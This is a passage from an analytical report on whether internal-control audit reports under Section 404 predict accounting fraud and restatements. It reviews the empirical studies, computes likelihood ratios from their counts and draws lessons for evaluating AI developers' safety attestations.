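Auditors often find weak controls only after the public has learned that the accounts were wrong. Donelson and colleagues cite Scholz (2014), who found that companies disclosed material weaknesses after 88% of fraudulent restatements. They also cite a 2010 fraud review by COSO, a body sponsored by American accounting associations. In the review's small sample, adverse reports "only highlighted already-announced reporting problems".

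Donelson and colleagues counted a fraud only if it came to light more than seven days after the company filed its control report, so that reports reacting to known frauds would not count as predictions. For a report filed on 1 March 2005, they counted frauds that emerged between 9 March 2005 and 8 March 2008. They dated each fraud by the first public sign of trouble, which was often the company's own announcement and could come long before any charges. The shortest gap between a report and that first sign was 40 days and the median was 464, so there can have been few auditors who were reacting to news of the fraud. The result also held when the researchers controlled for restatements that the company had announced in the year before the report.

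Another problem is that an adverse report might draw the attention of lawyers, journalists and regulators, who then find a fraud that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Companies with clean reports could be committing just as much fraud without being caught.

The first legal complaint or enforcement release mentioned the reported weakness in only three of the 36 frauds that followed an adverse report, and the results held without those three. A lawyer who had started from the control report would probably have cited it, because it would help the case. The paper acknowledges, though, that a report could have prompted an investigation without appearing in the complaint.

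Auditors might also search harder in the year after an adverse report. The study had no direct measure of effort, so it used audit fees that were unusually high given the company's characteristics as a proxy. Controlling for these fees did not remove the link between weaknesses and fraud.

Their last check uses the F-score, which Dechow and colleagues developed in 2011. The score uses patterns in a company's accounts, such as unusual growth in sales, to estimate how likely a misstatement is, so a company can score high even if no one has detected a misstatement. Companies with material weaknesses had an average score of 1.41, against 0.60 for their matched counterparts.

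This check adds only a little to the other two, because the F-score may not be a good measure of hidden fraud. In the same sample, it did not predict which companies would have a fraud come to light. Donelson and colleagues attribute this to its overlap with another variable, sales growth, but even without that variable the F-score was not statistically significant at the usual level. Some of the measured link may therefore still come from extra scrutiny.

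An investor need not care much about the difference, since a fraud costs shareholders money when it is discovered, whatever led to the discovery. Researchers comparing AI developers would have to care, because a developer that admitted a weak safeguard might attract people who test it and publish what they find. A developer that admitted nothing might then seem to have fewer failures.

### Honest errors

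Most misstatements are not frauds, and most safeguard failures at AI developers will probably not be deliberate either, so evidence on error is at least as relevant as evidence on fraud. Much of the evidence on error concerns accruals, the amounts a company records before the cash arrives or leaves. For example, a company that sells goods on credit in December must estimate how many customers will never pay. If the cash it later collects is far from the estimate, the accrual was poor. Researchers can measure this gap for thousands of companies without waiting for any of them to admit a mistake.

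In *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting* (2007), Doyle, Ge and McVay examined 705 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2005. These companies generally had poorly estimated accruals that did not turn into cash. But Donelson and colleagues point out that this link did not appear for weaknesses disclosed under Section 404. Those compulsory reports may have revealed milder problems than companies had disclosed earlier, though this is a guess.

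*The effect of SOX internal control deficiencies and their remediation* (2008), by Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues, also found worse accruals at companies that reported control problems. These companies had unusually large accruals that raised profits and unusually large ones that lowered them. This suggests mistakes more than manipulation, because a manager who wants to impress investors would push profits up. When an auditor confirmed that a company had fixed its reported problems, its accruals improved relative to those of companies that had not fixed theirs. This change over time is better evidence that controls matter than a comparison between different companies, because many of a company's other characteristics stay the same from one year to the next.

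Two master's students have tried to repeat this work, with mixed results. Penttinen (2016), in *The effect of SOX 404 material weaknesses and their remediation*, did not reproduce the link with accruals, while Rahmat did, using 241 companies that disclosed weaknesses between 2009 and 2013. Their theses deserve less weight than the larger studies.

Restatements are closer to what people usually mean by failure. Feng and Li (2010), a working paper described by Donelson and colleagues, excluded cases in which the restatement might have caused the adverse report. Companies with material weaknesses still had more than twice the restatement rate of other companies. The link also appeared for restatements that lowered the share price by more than the average of 2.3%, so it held for corrections that mattered to investors.

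Myllymäki (2013), in *The Persistence in the Association between Section 404 Material Weaknesses*, found that misstatements remained significantly more likely for two years after a company's last report of a material weakness, although the effect shrank over time. She attributes this to control problems that were more widespread than the companies had acknowledged.

The fraud cases fit that explanation. In the matched comparison, 35 firm-years with a weakness preceded a fraud. For 18 of those, the company later received a clean report before the fraud came to light. Donelson and colleagues suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fully repairing the problem. This is consistent with the finding that accruals improve after repairs, because repairs can help on average and still be incomplete at many companies. A clean report therefore deserves less trust when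 it comes shortly after an adverse one.

### Does the warning still hold?

The fraud study covers the first years of Section 404, when many companies were having their controls audited for the first time. Auditors reported material weaknesses in 17% of the sample's firm-years for 2004 but only 7% for 2007. The share of reports followed within three years by the discovery of fraud also fell, from 2.3% for 2004 to 0.9% for 2007.

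Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, find that the rate of material restatements has been relatively low since 2007 and seems to be falling. If companies with adverse reports are still twice as likely as others to have a material restatement, the difference in absolute risk is now smaller.

A search in December 2026 found no study that repeats the fraud test on reports issued after 2015, so it is uncertain whether the risk still doubles. Newer work supports parts of the argument. Guragai and Hutchison (2019), in *Material weakness disclosures and restatements*, find that a disclosed weakness is a stronger sign of poor financial reporting when an outside auditor took part in the assessment. Navarro-Velez, Roberts and colleagues, in *Predicting Internal Control Over Financial Reporting Quality*, built a score for how likely a company is to have a material weakness,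 and the score predicted restatements in several periods. Because the score is the researchers' estimate rather than the auditor's verdict, this result supports the link between weak controls and errors more than it supports the value of the published reports.

In the most recent test outside the United States, Marques examined companies on the Brazilian stock exchange from 2010 to 2018. Companies that reported more control deficiencies in one year were more likely to face disciplinary proceedings in the next, but reporting a deficiency had no significant link with measures of audit quality in the same year. The Brazilian rules differ from Section 404, and a disciplinary case is not the same as a fraud, so the study is at best indirect support for the American result.

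### Company-wide weaknesses and gaps in one process

The most useful finding for AI developers may be which weaknesses predict trouble. Donelson and colleagues separated company-wide weaknesses from those confined to a single account or process. Bad stock counts at one warehouse are a weakness in one process, whereas a shortage of trained accountants in the finance department is company-wide because those accountants work on everything. Of the 1,488 adverse reports, 917 included at least one company-wide weakness, and the other 571 described only problems in particular accounts or processes.

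This test covered only frauds that were already under way when the auditor reported. A company-wide weakness predicted about 2.4 times the odds of such a fraud. Companies with only process weaknesses had about the same odds as companies with clean reports, but that estimate is imprecise. Their true odds could plausibly be anywhere from less than half to a little more than twice those of companies with clean reports, so the data do not prove that process weaknesses are harmless.

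The paper considers three explanations for the link. A weakness might let managers falsify the account it affects, or it might make fraud easier throughout the company. Or the weakness might do no harm but be a sign that managers are careless or dishonest.

The authors compared the legal documents with the control reports for the 27 ongoing frauds that followed an adverse report, and found that only five lay in an area where the auditor had reported a weakness. This suggests that managers were generally not exploiting weak spots in particular accounts. Company-wide weaknesses still predicted fraud even without those five cases. Although most accounting frauds involve revenue, weaknesses in controls over revenue did not predict fraud, while other weaknesses did.

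If weak controls were only a sign of bad managers, adverse reports should also have predicted frauds that began later and lawsuits over misleading statements outside the accounts. Donelson and colleagues found no significant link with either. They concluded that company-wide weaknesses give executives a general opportunity to commit fraud, and the abstract of the published version (2017) keeps that conclusion. The evidence against the bad-manager explanation is weaker than the evidence from the 27 cases, because both estimates were positive and too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the one for ongoing fraud.

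The label "company-wide" also covers many different problems. Brooks's example is a company with no independent internal auditor reporting to the board, but only 33 of the adverse reports cited a missing or inadequate internal audit function, and only 17 cited a problem with the audit committee. By far the most common problem, cited in 748 reports, was that the accounting staff were too few or lacked skills or training. When the authors tested the types separately, only two predicted fraud at even a lenient standard of significance: problems with subsidiaries or related companies, and ethical or compliance problems among staff. They warn against reading much into this, because some types were rare and several often appeared together.

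Research on errors shows the same pattern. The link that Doyle and colleagues found between weak controls and poor accruals came from company-wide weaknesses, and Rahmat later found the same in a thesis. A plausible reason is that an auditor can check an account more closely if they know it is unreliable, whereas undertrained accounting staff could make errors in any account.

Weakness in one kind of control can even predict weakness in another. Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Vyas (2016), in *Is Operational Control Risk Informative of Undetected Financial Reporting Deficiencies?*, used data breaches as evidence of weak operational controls. Companies with such weaknesses were more likely to report weak financial controls later and to restate their accounts. A data breach does not by itself make the accounts wrong, so a likely explanation is that some companies maintain their controls poorly in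 general.

None of these studies examined an AI developer, but they suggest that weak governance at a developer may predict more failures than a gap in one filter does. No one has yet tested this. If it holds, an outsider should worry more about a developer with too few people checking its safeguards, or one where a product team can switch off a classifier without telling anyone, than about a classifier that misses requests in one language.

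The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological classifiers illustrates the difference. Anthropic could close the gap by turning the classifiers on. But if the gap lasted so long because nobody regularly checked where each safeguard was running, other safeguards could have been off for the same reason, and turning on the classifiers would not have fixed that. By the same reasoning, Anthropic's yearly check of its procedures looks more useful than it first seems, because repeated failures to follow them could be an early sign of trouble elsewhere.

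Donelson and colleagues favour an explanation about executives who falsify accounts, which may have little to do with an engineer who forgets a setting. The research on accruals is a closer parallel, because it concerns mistakes and also singles out company-wide weaknesses. Researchers could test the inference only if developers disclosed both kinds of weakness in a consistent form, which they do not yet do.

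## The case that a clean report says little

Critics of Section 404 point out that most companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong had earlier told investors that their controls worked. Of the 127 frauds that Donelson and colleagues counted, for example, 91 came to light after a clean report.

In *The ineffectiveness of internal controls reporting*, the law professor Ribstein (2011) mentioned the missing cash at the brokerage MF Global and many fraud suits against companies whose executives and auditors had approved the controls. He accepted that anecdotes were not enough and turned to the study by Rice and Weber, which is still the critics' main evidence.

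### Weaknesses that companies did not report

Only 32.4% of the restating companies that Rice and Weber studied had reported a material weakness in their controls while their accounts were wrong. The rest, and their auditors, had told investors that the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

Every company in the sample had a weakness at the time, so if one reported it and another did not, the difference must come from how well people looked for it or what they chose to report.

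Ge and McVay found that companies disclosing weaknesses tended to be small and unprofitable. But Rice and Weber found that, among companies that all had weaknesses, the smaller ones and those in poor financial health were more likely to report them. Some of the traits that studies associate with weak controls may therefore be traits of companies that report their weaknesses.

This method leaves out companies whose weak controls never led to a restatement, and Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to those companies, which might report their weaknesses either more or less readily.

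Some of the clean reports may also have been fair judgments when the auditors signed them, because a weakness is easier to recognise once everyone knows what went wrong. But hindsight could hardly explain the whole result. If a quarter of the companies that gave no warning had no weakness that anyone could have seen at the time, excluding them would raise the share that gave a warning only to about 39%.

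### Who stays silent

Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were large, paid their auditor high fees for services other than the audit, or used one of the largest audit firms.

The first and third associations suggest a motive. A company about to sell shares or borrow money has a strong reason to avoid announcing that its accounts may be unreliable. An auditor who also earns large fees from a client for other work has more to lose by upsetting it. But these are statistical associations, and none of them shows that a particular manager or auditor hid anything.

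The result for the largest audit firms is the hardest to interpret, as the authors recognise, because the auditor also checks the accounts and so affects which companies have to restate. If the largest firms catch most errors before publication, the clients that still have to restate would be those with the best-hidden problems, and few of them would have reported a weakness. The largest firms could then look worse in this sample even if they were better at finding weaknesses overall.

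Companies were more likely to report an existing weakness if they were in financial distress, had previously reported weaknesses or restated their accounts, had recently changed their auditor or managers, or had an auditor who put in more effort. New managers may find it easier to admit a problem they can blame on their predecessors, and an auditor who works harder will probably find more problems.

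In Rice and Weber's sample, large companies with famous auditors were the most likely to leave an existing weakness out of their reports, though a clean report from such a company looks especially reassuring to outsiders. The leading AI developers are also large and need a great deal of outside capital, so they may be similarly tempted to leave out weaknesses when they describe their safeguards.

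### Failure to find and failure to disclose

A company's report may omit a weakness because nobody found it, or because someone found it and left it out, perhaps by classifying it as a significant deficiency, which does not change the published opinion. Rice and Weber tried to separate these two causes and concluded that incentives influence both.

Researchers with access to the regulator's confidential records have since found that auditors often miss weaknesses. In *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used PCAOB data on companies' control deficiencies and on the mistakes that inspectors found in audits of controls. They found that a significant cause of unreported weaknesses was auditors' failure to identify the relevant controls.

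An auditor might, for example, test the two-signature rule thoroughly but never check who can add suppliers to the payment system. An employee who can add a fake supplier could get two people to sign a false invoice in good faith. The rule would still pass every test, and the auditor would honestly issue a clean report.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) provides evidence that auditors could have found more weaknesses in clients' controls. When PCAOB inspectors reported more faults in an audit firm's work on controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions. The additional opinions went to clients that deserved them, so the firm had not just become more cautious with everyone. Higher fault rates also led to higher audit fees, which suggests that clients paid for the extra work.

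*Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk* (Calvin, 2017), a doctoral dissertation, explains some of the missed weaknesses by arguing that auditors can follow the standards and still find weaknesses late. Under the standards, auditors who find one weakness must adjust their checks of the accounts to the higher risk, but they can decide whether to search for further weaknesses at the same time. An auditor with a deadline may put that search off until the next year.

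Calvin tested this on 8,648 firm-years from 2004 to 2013. Companies with an adverse report in one year were more likely to disclose new weaknesses in the next. Those new weaknesses were associated with misstatements in the earlier year's accounts, which suggests they already existed that year. This pattern was stronger where auditors had less time to finish the audit or more problems to deal with.

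He also took a smaller group of companies that had restated their accounts, and checked whether the auditor had reported a weakness in the area that was wrong. Auditors had done so in the year of the misstatement in only about 4% of cases. In about 30%, they did so one to three years later. In the other 66%, they had still not done so after three years.

Calvin's interpretation makes the 4% less damning. On this reading, auditors who know of a weakness in, say, the stock accounts check those accounts closely enough to keep them accurate, and the serious errors turn up in accounts they checked less closely.

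Some of the later matches may also have a simpler cause than postponed testing. If a company discovers in 2010 that its 2009 revenue was wrong, its 2010 control report will probably list a weakness in revenue controls, no matter how thorough the auditor's own tests were.

Heavier penalties could improve reports if managers and auditors are hiding weaknesses they know about, but if they don't know about them, they need to do more or better testing. In practice, the two problems overlap. Aobdia and colleagues found that auditors failed to detect weaknesses partly because of their incentives and partly because they lacked expertise. People may search less thoroughly for weaknesses they would rather not find.

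### What it costs to report a weakness

*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) suggests that companies have good reason not to want to find a material weakness. Of the 659 companies in the study that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, only 134 (20%) had reported a material weakness beforehand. Of the 525 that had not, 314 acknowledged one when they restated.

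The 20% is lower than the 32.4% in the earlier study, probably because this sample includes companies that never acknowledged a weakness. Among the 448 companies that acknowledged one before or after the restatement, 30% had given a warning, which is close to the earlier figure.

The researchers then compared the two groups on SEC enforcement, shareholder class actions, departures of the chief executive or chief financial officer within a year, and changes of auditor. They found no evidence that any of these was more likely at companies that had stayed silent, and most were less likely.

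The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* reports that companies that had warned investors were 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action, 15 to 26% more likely to lose a top manager and 6 to 9% more likely to change auditors. They were also about 6% more likely to face SEC action, although the evidence for this was weaker. The comparison allowed for the size of the misstatement, how long it had lasted and how far the share price fell. Companies that had not warned investors fared no worse, even in cases with signs of deliberate misstatement.

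Rice and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that managers who have reported a weakness can't plausibly claim they didn't know about it when the accounts turn out to be wrong. Weber said he was only mildly surprised that silent companies escaped punishment, but much more surprised that companies that took the law seriously were punished.

A finance director who hears in November that the stock counts at several warehouses may be unreliable has three options. She could report a material weakness, but if an error later emerges, her report will be evidence against her. She could have the problem graded as a significant deficiency, which investors would never see. The third option, which is the safest for her and the worst for investors, is not to order a recount, which would let her truthfully say that she had no firm evidence of a weakness.

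The study compares only companies that ended up restating, so it does not prove that staying silent is better for a company overall. A finance director has to decide whether to report a problem before she knows whether the accounts are wrong, and reporting it might lead the company to fix it and avoid a restatement. The companies that gave a warning may also have had worse problems in ways the researchers could not measure. Many of the silent companies had presumably not found their weaknesses, so their lighter treatment does not mean that regulators tolerate concealment.

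Daniel Goelzer, a former acting chairman of the PCAOB, warns companies in Global Compliance News not to use the study to decide what to disclose. If the SEC found that people had intentionally withheld a known weakness, he thinks it would quite likely act against them, including any audit committee members who knew. That would deter managers from hiding a weakness they already have evidence of, but it would do little to persuade them to look for one.

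Rice and colleagues call for stricter enforcement, arguing that federal law already forbids misleading statements about material facts. But they concede that strict enforcement would be difficult because reporting on controls involves so much judgment. Ege, who co-wrote the fraud study that supports the other side, told CPA Practice Advisor (2017) that his results might explain why some companies are reluctant to report weaknesses, and should give regulators a further reason to penalise omissions.

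Auditors can also lose business by reporting weaknesses. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) found that audit offices that issued more adverse opinions on controls grew more slowly afterwards. The study looked only at clients that had received clean opinions, because those that receive adverse ones often change auditors. Rowe's explanation for the slower growth was that "word gets around." According to CFO Dive, an earlier version covering 885 offices between 2004 and 2016 found that reporting a weakness at one or more clients reduced the next year's fee growth by about 8%.

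The partner who signs an adverse opinion may also suffer. Bakke, Cowle and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Partners Who Issue Adverse Internal Control Opinions?*, found that audit firms were significantly more likely to reassign partners who had issued an adverse opinion to any client in the previous year. Those partners also ended up with lower-fee and less prestigious clients. Some of these moves might have innocent reasons, such as a client's wish for a fresh start. But seeing colleagues lose good clients after adverse opinions could still discourage other partners from issuing them, whatever the reasons for the moves.

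The extra lawsuits also strengthen a doubt about the fraud study by Donelson and colleagues, which counted settled class actions as frauds. If companies that report weaknesses are more likely than other companies to be sued for the same misconduct, the study overstates the fraud risk associated with an adverse report.

### Warnings that come too late

An adverse report gives little warning if it comes after the bad news. *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010), a study for COSO, examined 347 companies that the SEC had accused of fraud between 1998 and 2007. Among the companies subject to Section 404, auditors had found the controls effective unless the company had already announced a restatement or another correction. The study concluded that adverse opinions "were not diagnostic of future reporting problems".

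The relevant sample is too small for this to be strong evidence against the idea of an early warning. Most of the frauds took place before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and only 61 of the companies had issued fraudulent accounts for periods after 2002. Fewer still had to publish a Section 404 report, and the authors say that number was too small to support significant conclusions. Donelson and colleagues had 127 cases and excluded frauds that were public when the auditor reported, so their result deserves more weight.

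Scholz's *Financial Restatement Trends in the United States* has much better data on timing. It covers serious restatements between 2005 and 2012, those in which a company announced that investors should no longer rely on its earlier annual accounts. For companies that needed an outside attestation, Scholz compared the control reports published before and after these announcements.

Before their restatements were announced, 22% of the companies had reported a material weakness. That share was 29% in the first year of the data and usually 17% or 18% from 2009 onwards, so the decline that Rice and Weber noticed seems to have continued. After the announcement, 67% of control reports disclosed a weakness, and 88% did where the restatement involved fraud or revenue.

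The reports were therefore about three times as likely to mention a weakness once the public knew that the accounts were wrong. The third of later reports that were still clean are not necessarily mistaken. As Scholz points out, a company may have found and fixed a weakness before the end of the year, and the repair may even have exposed the old error.

### Cunningham's testimony to Congress

In June 2025 Cunningham, a corporate governance scholar, made several of these points to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. His main point in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025) was "Compliance ≠ Accuracy", meaning that a company's accounts can be accurate despite weak controls or misstated despite strong ones. He recommended that Congress exempt more companies with low revenue from outside attestation.

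Cunningham argues that companies now design controls to be easy for auditors to check, whether or not the controls work well. This could happen with the two-signature rule. An auditor can count the signatures on a sample of payment forms, but will find it much harder to establish whether the second person read the invoice before signing. A company that wants a clean report will make sure that the forms are complete. If both signers approve everything, the control will pass its test without stopping any improper payments.

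Nobody in this example lies, and the auditor tests the right control, but the clean report provides little information because the test covers only the part of the control that leaves a record. Cunningham adds that documenting controls takes up auditors' time, leaving less for the difficult accounting judgments that often lead to restatements. He attributes this to practitioners and gives no measurements, so it is better treated as a plausible complaint than as a finding.

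His statistics make control reports look worse than they are because they compare two different measures. He told Congress that between 2013 and 2022 only 8 to 26% of control reports before a serious restatement cited the relevant issue, while 50 to 60% did so afterwards. He concluded that the reports mostly identify problems after the fact instead of warning of them. According to the passages quoted in his endnotes, the lower range counts reports that named at least one of the accounting problems behind the later restatement. The higher range applies to eight of the ten years and counts reports that disclosed any material weakness after the restatement, which is much easier than naming the right problem in advance.

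The figures come from the Center for Audit Quality, a body affiliated with the American accountants' professional institute. Its *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) explains that companies with reported weaknesses were more likely to restate than companies with effective controls, although the Center's own summary also stated that weakness disclosures did not predict restatements. The disclosures usually failed to predict which accounting problem would cause the restatement.

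This agrees with Donelson and colleagues' finding that fraud seldom lay in an area the auditor had criticised. It also fits Calvin's explanation that auditors take extra care with the accounts they know to be weak. An adverse report can be a reason to worry about the company in general but a poor guide to where the error is.

Cunningham also argues that continued restatements suggest the Act has not materially reduced errors. But by his own figures, restatements fell 73%, from 1,788 in 2006 to 479 in 2024, while the number of public companies fell by less than half over a slightly longer period. Measuring from the 2006 peak may exaggerate the improvement, because it came soon after the new rules, when many companies were examining their controls closely for the first time. The figures also don't show that control reports caused the fall, but it is hard to use them as evidence that nothing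 improved.

### Two readings of the same figures

Defenders of the reports reply that even if most failures follow clean reports, an adverse report is still informative, provided that adverse reports are more common before failures than at other times.

Scholz shows that companies that later made a serious restatement were more likely to have reported a material weakness. Before restating, 22% of these companies had reported one, whereas 7% of reports by companies that did not restate disclosed one. The gap was at least ten percentage points in every year of her data.

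In the same counts, 33,352 control reports from those years came with an auditor's opinion. Of those opinions, 30,873 were clean and 2,479 were adverse.

| Control report | Number of reports | Followed by a serious restatement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30,873 | 668 | 2.2% |
| Adverse | 2,479 | 193 | 7.8% |
| All | 33,352 | 861 | 2.6% |

This table gives both camps some support. The risk of a restatement was more than three times as high after an adverse report as after a clean one, as the defenders would expect. Yet 668 of the 861 restatements followed a clean report, and knowing that a company's report was clean lowers the estimated risk only from 2.6% to 2.2%. Because the table links each restatement to a single report, and many restatements correct several years of accounts, more than 668 clean reports accompanied wrong accounts.

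No serious restatement followed 98% of clean reports, but such restatements are so rare that an auditor who approved every company without looking would have been right, by that standard, more than 97% of the time. The head of the Center for Audit Quality, which paid for the study, nevertheless wrote in her introduction that managers and auditors had assessed controls appropriately in "the overwhelming majority of cases".

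The two sides cite similar numbers. Ege defended the reports because adverse ones had preceded almost 30% of the frauds that came to light. Rice and Weber criticised them because only 32.4% of the companies in their sample had given a warning. The samples and methods differ, but both results imply that roughly 70% of the failures came without a warning. A list of companies that contains 30% of future frauds might still help a regulator with limited staff, but clean reports would be of little use to a pension fund that relied on them to avoid trouble.

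Unreported weaknesses may even mean that controls matter more than the defenders' results suggest. If many companies with clean reports had weak controls, then a comparison of clean and adverse reports partly compares companies with weak controls to each other, and the measured gap in failures would be smaller than the true gap between good and bad controls. The extra lawsuits against companies that report weaknesses have the opposite effect on the fraud results, making the gap look larger, and nobody has established which effect is stronger.

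The main remaining dispute is why adverse reports became rarer after the first years. Weber thinks the penalty study goes "a fair way" towards showing that companies were failing to report weaknesses rather than having fewer of them. The study does show that companies had a motive not to report. But Scholz found that serious restatements fell from nearly 1,000 in 2005 to 255 in 2012, which would be surprising if controls had not improved at all. The share of restatements with a prior warning fell over the same years, so controls probably improved while the reports also became less revealing, though how much each contributed is unknown.

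The two sides also can't determine how many failures the reports prevented by prompting companies to repair their controls in time. Beasley and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure this effect. Rice and Weber could not measure it either, because their sample excludes companies that avoided the error.

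## How far a report should shift the estimate of failure

Defenders of control reports cite failures that followed adverse reports, while critics cite failures that followed clean ones. Doctors face the same problem with a test that catches some patients and misses others, and they handle it with likelihood ratios. For control reports, there would be one ratio for adverse reports and another for clean ones, and a reader can multiply an earlier estimate of the odds of failure by the ratio that applies.

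### Sensitivity, false alarms and likelihood ratios

A reader can treat an adverse report as a positive test for future failure. The test's sensitivity is the share of later failures that were preceded by an adverse report. Its false-alarm rate is the share of reports with no later failure that were adverse. Medical writers usually give the specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. The term "false alarm" is a little unfair to auditors, because a company can have a real material weakness and, by luck, make no material error.

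A reader wants to know how probable a failure is given the report's result, which neither the sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate gives alone. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) explains that sensitivity is the probability of a positive result in someone who has the disease, whereas a doctor needs the probability of disease in someone with a positive result. The likelihood ratio connects the two. For an adverse report, it is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. For a clean report, it is one minus the sensitivity, divided by one minus the false-alarm rate. A ratio of 1 leaves the reader's estimate unchanged.

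The ratio applies to odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 80% is odds of 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

odds of failure after reading the report = odds before reading it × likelihood ratio

In Habibzadeh's example, a blood test for prostate cancer has a sensitivity of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 7%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 10. That result would raise an 80-year-old patient's chance of cancer from 80% to about 98%, but a 25-year-old's from 0.5% to less than 5%. Serious corporate failures are rare, so even after a good warning, failure would usually remain unlikely.

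Parikh, Parikh and colleagues (2009) give doctors a rough scale in *Likelihood ratios*. A likelihood ratio above 10 indicates a large and often conclusive increase in the likelihood of disease, one between 2 and 5 indicates a small increase, and one between 1 and 2 indicates a minimal increase.

### A worked example from the fraud study

Donelson and colleagues studied 14,093 annual reports on controls, and 127 frauds came to light within three years of a report. The following table counts each fraud once.

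| Control report | Fraud came to light | No fraud counted | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 36 | 1,452 | 1,488 |
| Clean | 91 | 12,514 | 12,605 |
| All | 127 | 13,966 | 14,093 |

The sensitivity is 36 out of 127, or about 28%, and the false-alarm rate is 1,452 out of 13,966, or about 10.4%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 2.7 for an adverse report (28% divided by 10.4%) and about 0.8 for a clean report (72% divided by 90%).

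Before reading any report, an investor would put the chance of fraud at 127 in 14,093, or 0.90%. An adverse report raises that to about 2.4%, and a clean one lowers it to about 0.72%. On the medical scale, the adverse report is a small piece of evidence, and the clean report lowers the odds by only a fifth.

Whether a 2.4% risk is worth acting on depends on what the reader can do about it. If a regulator investigated every company with an adverse report, it would find one fraud for about every 41 investigations, compared with one for every 111 if it picked companies at random. It would still miss 91 of the 127 frauds. Acting on every adverse report would produce 1,452 false alarms while catching 36 frauds, so it is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching a fraud is more than about 40 times the harm of a false alarm. Asking the finance director a few pointed questions would probably meet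 that test, but selling a large shareholding might not.

The ratio of 2.7 is probably too high, because companies appear in the sample in several years and a single fraud can follow as many as three reports. The table counts a fraud as flagged if any of those reports was adverse, but it counts false alarms one report at a time. The figure of 36 also seems to be a count of reports rather than frauds, because the paper's matched comparison includes 35 of the 36 as separate company-years. A fraud that followed two adverse reports would therefore appear twice.

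Counting everything by report avoids the mismatch. Of the 225 reports that preceded a fraud, 36 (16%) were adverse, which lowers the likelihood ratio to about 1.5. The chance of fraud is still 2.4% after an adverse report, but it is now 1.5% after a clean one, so the type of report makes much less difference.

The paper's regression estimates fall between these two readings. The regressions compare adverse reports directly with clean ones, so the comparable figure is 2.7 divided by 0.8, or about 3.4, on the first reading and about 1.6 on the second. The regressions also hold other company characteristics constant, and they give 1.9 or 2.1. The press release on the published version, the American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule* (2017), similarly puts the rate of fraud after adverse reports about 80% or 90% above that of companies in general.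 (The release rounds the totals, so the exact ones above come from the 2015 working paper and may differ slightly from the final version.) A reader who wants one working figure could let an adverse report roughly double the odds of fraud and a clean one reduce them by about a tenth.

The figures for restatements are similar, which is reassuring because they cover a different kind of failure and a longer period. In Scholz's counts for 2005 to 2012, an adverse report preceded 22.4% of serious restatements, and the false-alarm rate was 7.0%. The likelihood ratios are therefore about 3.2 for an adverse report and 0.83 for a clean one. But Habibzadeh warns that a test's sensitivity and specificity depend on whom researchers studied and what they compared the test with. In finance, adverse reports became much rarer even during the years of the fraud study, so these ratios may no longer hold exactly.

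### Several reports on one company

Doctors often combine tests by multiplying their likelihood ratios. In one of Parikh and colleagues' examples, a suspicious eye scan on its own raises the probability of glaucoma from 2.5% to about 38%. If the patient also has raised eye pressure and a damaged optic nerve, the probability rises to almost 99%.

Multiplying the odds is valid only if each result adds new information, and successive control reports on one company do not. Donelson and colleagues found that a second consecutive adverse report added no significant risk to the first. The number of areas in which the auditor found weaknesses added no significant risk either, after they controlled for the adverse opinion itself. An investor who multiplied the odds by 2.7 for each of three bad years would raise them about twentyfold, which these results do not support. Similarly, if an AI developer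 describes one test of a classifier in a risk report, a system card and a blog post, the reader has one piece of evidence.

### What the 32.4% measures

The 32.4% that Rice and Weber found looks like a sensitivity, and it is close to the 28% in the fraud example. But every company in their sample had a weakness, so their figure is the share of companies that reported a weakness they already had. Sensitivity covers all failures, including those at companies where nobody ever identified a weakness. The two quantities are related as follows:

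sensitivity = share of failing companies that had a weakness × share of those companies that reported it in time

In the counts that the American Accounting Association published from the later study by Rice, Weber and Wu, about 68% of the restating companies acknowledged a weakness at some point, and 30% of those had done so before restating. Multiplying the two percentages gives the study's sensitivity of 20%.

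Separating the two factors helps in deciding what to fix. Better searching and more candour can raise the share of weaknesses that companies report. But if many failures happened at companies with sound controls, even perfectly honest reports would give no warning of them. Some of the companies that never acknowledged a weakness may have failed despite having sound controls, while others may have kept quiet about their weaknesses.

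Neither study can supply a likelihood ratio, because neither includes companies that did not fail. Suppose that 32% of failing companies had received an adverse report. If 32% of the other companies had received one too, the reports would not help predict failure. If only 3% had, the likelihood ratio would be almost 11, which is large by the standards of medical testing. The critics' best-known figure could therefore come from an excellent warning system or a useless one. Determining which requires the reports of companies that did not fail.

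### How many years of AI data it would take

Accounting researchers could estimate these ratios because they had thousands of companies to compare. Only a few developers make the most capable AI models, and researchers would have to wait for serious failures to accumulate before they could test those developers' attestations in the same way.

Suppose that a developer without credible attestation has 0.2 serious failures a year, or one every five years, and that a developer with it has 0.1. Both rates are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured the real ones. The formula for the length of such a study appears in *Sample Size Requirements for Comparison of Rates*, a page of biostatistics notes based on a 1991 manual for field trials against tropical diseases. For two groups of equal size, it is:

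T = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two failure rates, and T is the observation time each group needs, in developer-years (one developer observed for one year). The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if attestation made no difference, the study would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance that the study detects the difference if it is real, at 80%.

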